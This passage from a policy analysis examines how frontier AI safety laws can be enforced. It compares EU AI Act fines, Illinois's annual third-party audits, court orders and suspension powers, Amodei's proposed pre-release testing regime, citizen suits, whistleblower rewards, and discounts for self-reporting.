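Regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue, and one of the largest so far, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was about 1.1% of the company's revenue for the previous year. If the Commission imposed the same share of the maximum in the launch example, the fine would be about $250 million, and the expected cost, about $63 million, would still exceed the gain.

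Using the preceding year's revenue helps companies that are growing quickly. If the company in the example had earned only $4.5 billion the year before, the maximum would be $135 million and the expected cost about $34 million. The formula is harsh in other cases. Alphabet could owe $12 billion over a minor model, because the formula counts all of its revenue, most of which comes from advertising. A start-up with €50 million in turnover could in theory owe €15 million, or 30% of that turnover, though the Commission has to keep its fines proportionate.

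The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that this year's amendments postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. They did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent developers the first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk.

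The European Commission does not appear to have fined any model developer by early December. It describes technical discussions with companies as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", so fines may be rare. The office is also small for the job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's model-evaluation unit has 36 staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

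An American state that copied the EU's formula would meet strong opposition, since trade groups called even California's $1 million maximum excessive. It might also face a constitutional challenge. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a case about punitive damages, the US Supreme Court said a state may not punish a company for conduct that was lawful where it happened. A developer could argue that a fine based on worldwide revenue has a similar effect. Basing the fine on revenue from the state's own residents would weaken that argument but also make the fine much smaller.

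Large fines also deter little when violations are unlikely to be discovered. In the first section's example of a violation deep inside a company, the combined chance of a penalty was 0.8%. Even a $900 million fine would then have an expected cost of $7.2 million, so the company would still profit from skipping the tests.

### What Illinois's auditors will check

From 2028, Illinois will send an outsider to look. The Illinois General Assembly's text sets these rules for the yearly audit:

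| | What the Illinois Act requires |
|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later |
| Who may audit | A third party with demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or hiring experts in frontier AI safety |
| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; the developer may pay the auditor, but not according to the result |
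| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents; the developer may restrict copying and note-taking |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the act's section on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements |
| What the report contains | Whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations and the reasons for them, an assessment of internal controls, and the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest |
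| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted copy, within 30 days after the developer receives the report |
| Penalty for having no audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

If a company promised three weeks of testing but stopped after four days, an auditor with this access could discover that from the test logs. The published report would then give the Attorney General much of the evidence for a lawsuit.

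The act limits the audit to a single section, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the act. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections. An auditor might still come across a hidden incident, because the framework has to explain how the developer responds to incidents.

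The auditor still checks the developer mainly against its own framework, so a vague promise leaves little to check. The auditor must also assess "internal controls", but DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the act doesn't define the term. An auditor could therefore examine whether anyone at the company has the authority to stop a release, or merely confirm that the right job titles exist.

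The developer also decides what to redact before it sends the report to the state. DLA Piper finds no explicit right for officials to see the full version. But the act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps by subpoena. The auditor has no duty to warn the state directly, and the act sets no penalty for a careless audit.

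The most serious weakness may be that the developer chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the result. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. In a randomised trial published in 2013, they assigned auditors to plants at random, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. Auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

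Illinois could copy this with few changes, because its emergency agency will already collect fees from large developers to run the law. The agency could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. Finding enough qualified auditors who don't depend on the developers for other work would be harder. The 2028 start leaves roughly a year and a half to build that expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. DLA Piper reports that the draft Great American AI Act in Congress would have the federal government license and oversee auditors. That might keep out the weakest ones.

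Audits and fines raise the cost of a violation much more together than separately. In the next table, an audit raises the chance of discovering the hidden violation from 5% to 60% (an invented figure), and the other chances stay the same.

| | Expected cost of a $1 million fine | Expected cost of a $900 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of discovery | $8,000 | $7.2 million |
| 60% chance of discovery | $96,000 | $86.4 million |

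Only the bottom-right combination exceeds the $23 million gain. Illinois has chosen the bottom-left one, so its audits will have to deter violations mainly through publicity, customers and lawsuits under other laws.

### Power to stop a model

A state can also threaten to take the model off the market. If a single model brings in half of a company's $30 billion in annual revenue, a suspension costs about $41 million a day in sales. With a 25% chance of suspension, the expected loss from three days off the market would exceed the gain from the early launch, assuming customers didn't switch to the company's older models.

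Governments can stop a product in several ways:

| | Who decides | When the company has to stop | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court order | A judge, at the state's request | Once the state has persuaded the judge | May come too late |
| Suspension | An agency | When the agency orders it; the company can appeal afterwards | A mistake takes a safe model away from its users |
| Licence | An agency, in advance | It can't start without approval | Careful companies have to wait too |

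California could suspend Cruise quickly because the company needed permits to operate, but no state issues a permit for releasing an AI model. The EU doesn't license models either, but the Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

California came close to adopting a stronger version of the court order in 2024. SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. It would have let the Attorney General seek a court order before anyone was hurt and damages after a disaster. Before training began, developers would also have needed a way to shut down every copy of the model under their control. The ban on dangerous releases would have given judges a rule to enforce, whereas under SB 53 a judge could at most hold a company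 to its own framework.

Governor Newsom's veto message focused on which models SB 1047 covered. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. These are not objections to court orders themselves, and lawmakers could add court orders to SB 53 without reviving the rest of SB 1047.

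Dario Amodei's plan of 30 November 2026 goes well beyond SB 1047. He had already argued in June that the time had come for binding rules. Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which have to pass technical tests before they fly. The new essay outlines legislation with five parts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains most of them in detail:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, not just before release.
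- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, as bank examiners do.
- A company would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days.
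- An agency would hold back models that reached set levels of capability without matching safeguards.

Parekh says the combined power to block training is close to a licence to train. The plan's 60-day wait leaves less room for argument than a promise of "appropriate" testing, so a violation would be easier to prove. On-site evaluators could see whether the company waited. A blocked training run would cost a developer far more than $1 million.

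Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a much shorter wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. A rival has no way to enforce that promise. OpenAI's leaders published a proposal for shared limits on the same day as Amodei's, but Parekh notes that they named no government role or means of enforcement.

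David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He argued that the rules impose fixed costs which "big labs can absorb" and start-ups can't. Fixed costs do weigh more on smaller companies. A $3 million audit would take 0.6% of revenue from a company that earns $500 million, but 0.01% from one that earns $30 billion. Sacks also worried about the many small custom models that businesses build. A law that used the states' computing threshold would exempt most of those. A revenue threshold could protect start-ups, but it would leave some dangerous models uncovered.

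Critics on the other side think Amodei already has too much influence. Karpf, writing about Amodei's earlier essay in September, asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. The November plan partly addresses this by giving the final decision to a government agency, but it doesn't remove the concern that the leading company is helping to choose the rules.

The agency would need to be competent. Blocking a safe model can cost the developer tens of millions of dollars a day and deprive hospitals or businesses of a tool they rely on. Approving a dangerous one may reassure people who should be worried. The agency could also use its power against companies the government dislikes. According to Parekh, Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

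Few governments have the necessary expertise, and states have less than the EU, which is already short of staff. The measuring tools are also unfinished. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a separate proposal from OpenAI and found that the proposal described federal preemption far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors the system would depend on. Amodei's capability thresholds would need these too. A state could more realistically ask a judge for an order in a clear case than decide in advance whether every new model may proceed.

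### Private lawsuits and rewards for informants

Each of the three state laws lets only one official seek civil penalties. Legislators could let others sue when that official doesn't. Cutting a safety test short may injure nobody, so a law that let only victims sue wouldn't cover it. Legislators could instead follow the federal Clean Water Act, which lets citizens with a sufficient stake sue polluters for penalties that go to the US Treasury. Those citizens have to give 60 days' notice and can't sue if the government is already pursuing the violation diligently in court.

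Under a rule like this, the Midas Project could have asked a judge whether OpenAI's missing risk tiers broke SB 53. Even a defeat would have been useful, because no court has yet interpreted the law. But an AI watchdog has only what the developer chooses to publish, whereas citizens who sue over water pollution can use the discharge figures that factories file. Private suits would therefore help most with the violations that are already easiest to detect.

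Illinois has had a mixed experience with private enforcement. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people sue companies that collect fingerprints or face scans without consent, for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that every scan counted as a separate violation, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion for scanning employees' fingerprints. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery. A private right to sue over AI frameworks would need to define a single violation clearly from the start, which none of the three state laws does.

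Paying informants would help expose violations that outsiders can't see. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays people between 10% and 30% of the money collected when their original information leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in penalties. It has paid over $2 billion since the programme began, including nearly $279 million to one person in 2023.

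The same scheme would do almost nothing under SB 53, because rewards, like audits, work much better when fines are large. A single maximum fine of $1 million wouldn't exceed the SEC's threshold. Even without that threshold, a 30% reward would be only $300,000, much less than many AI researchers could lose in shares. If the fine were $900 million, the reward would be between $90 million and $270 million.

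Rewards for reporting violations could change behaviour even if few people claimed them. In the earlier example, ten employees know about a shortened test. A reward that raised each employee's chance of reporting it from 5% to 10% would raise the chance of at least one report from about 40% to 65%. Managers who know this might not shorten the test.

Employers object that rewards encourage staff to bypass internal channels, or to let a small problem grow until it would earn a larger reward. The SEC partly addresses this by letting an employee report internally first and treating her tip as made on that date if she goes to the SEC within 120 days. Rewards also attract weak claims, and an attorney general's office with a handful of AI specialists might struggle to review them. The EU has nonetheless chosen to invite more tips through a new whistleblower tool. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three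 complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes the tool, which accepts anonymous tips from people who work with AI developers.

### When larger penalties backfire

A penalty can be too large as well as too small. Gary Becker's economic approach to punishment suggests a fine equal to the harm divided by the chance of punishment. If a late transparency report does $100,000 of harm and the chance of punishment is 25%, the fine would be $400,000. A company that expected to pay $900 million might hold back a useful model for weeks while its lawyers checked the paperwork.

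The same formula gives a different fine for a dangerous release. Suppose that skipping a biological test adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that kills 100,000 people, or ten deaths on average. American agencies value preventing a death at about $13 million, so the expected harm is $130 million and the matching fine is $520 million. These risks are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones well. But over-deterrence is a much better argument against huge fines for late documents than for knowingly skipping a test for catastrophic risk. A law could set a different maximum fine for each violation, as a draft of SB 53 did.

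Larger fines would also give developers more reason to write vague frameworks, so state lawmakers who raised fines would need to set minimum commitments that the frameworks must contain. EU law leaves less room for vagueness because it requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks regardless of their own policies.

The effect on honesty is harder to fix. An incident report can reveal that the company broke its framework, so a larger fine for the breach gives the company more reason not to report the incident. Europe already seems to have an underreporting problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, to the EU's AI Office. It suggests that legal uncertainty about the duty to report may partly explain this,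 and recommends stronger incentives for voluntary reports.

One such incentive is a discount for owning up. A company that cares only about money will report a violation if

R < p × H

where R is the fine after a voluntary report, H the fine for a violation the company hid, and p the chance that the state discovers it anyway. If H is $100 million and p is 10%, any R below $10 million makes reporting the cheaper choice. If H is only $1 million, R has to be below $100,000. A severe penalty for concealment therefore gives the state more room to be lenient with companies that come forward.

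In American aviation, a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer that found a gap in its monitoring and reported it, but not one that chose to stop its tests after four days.
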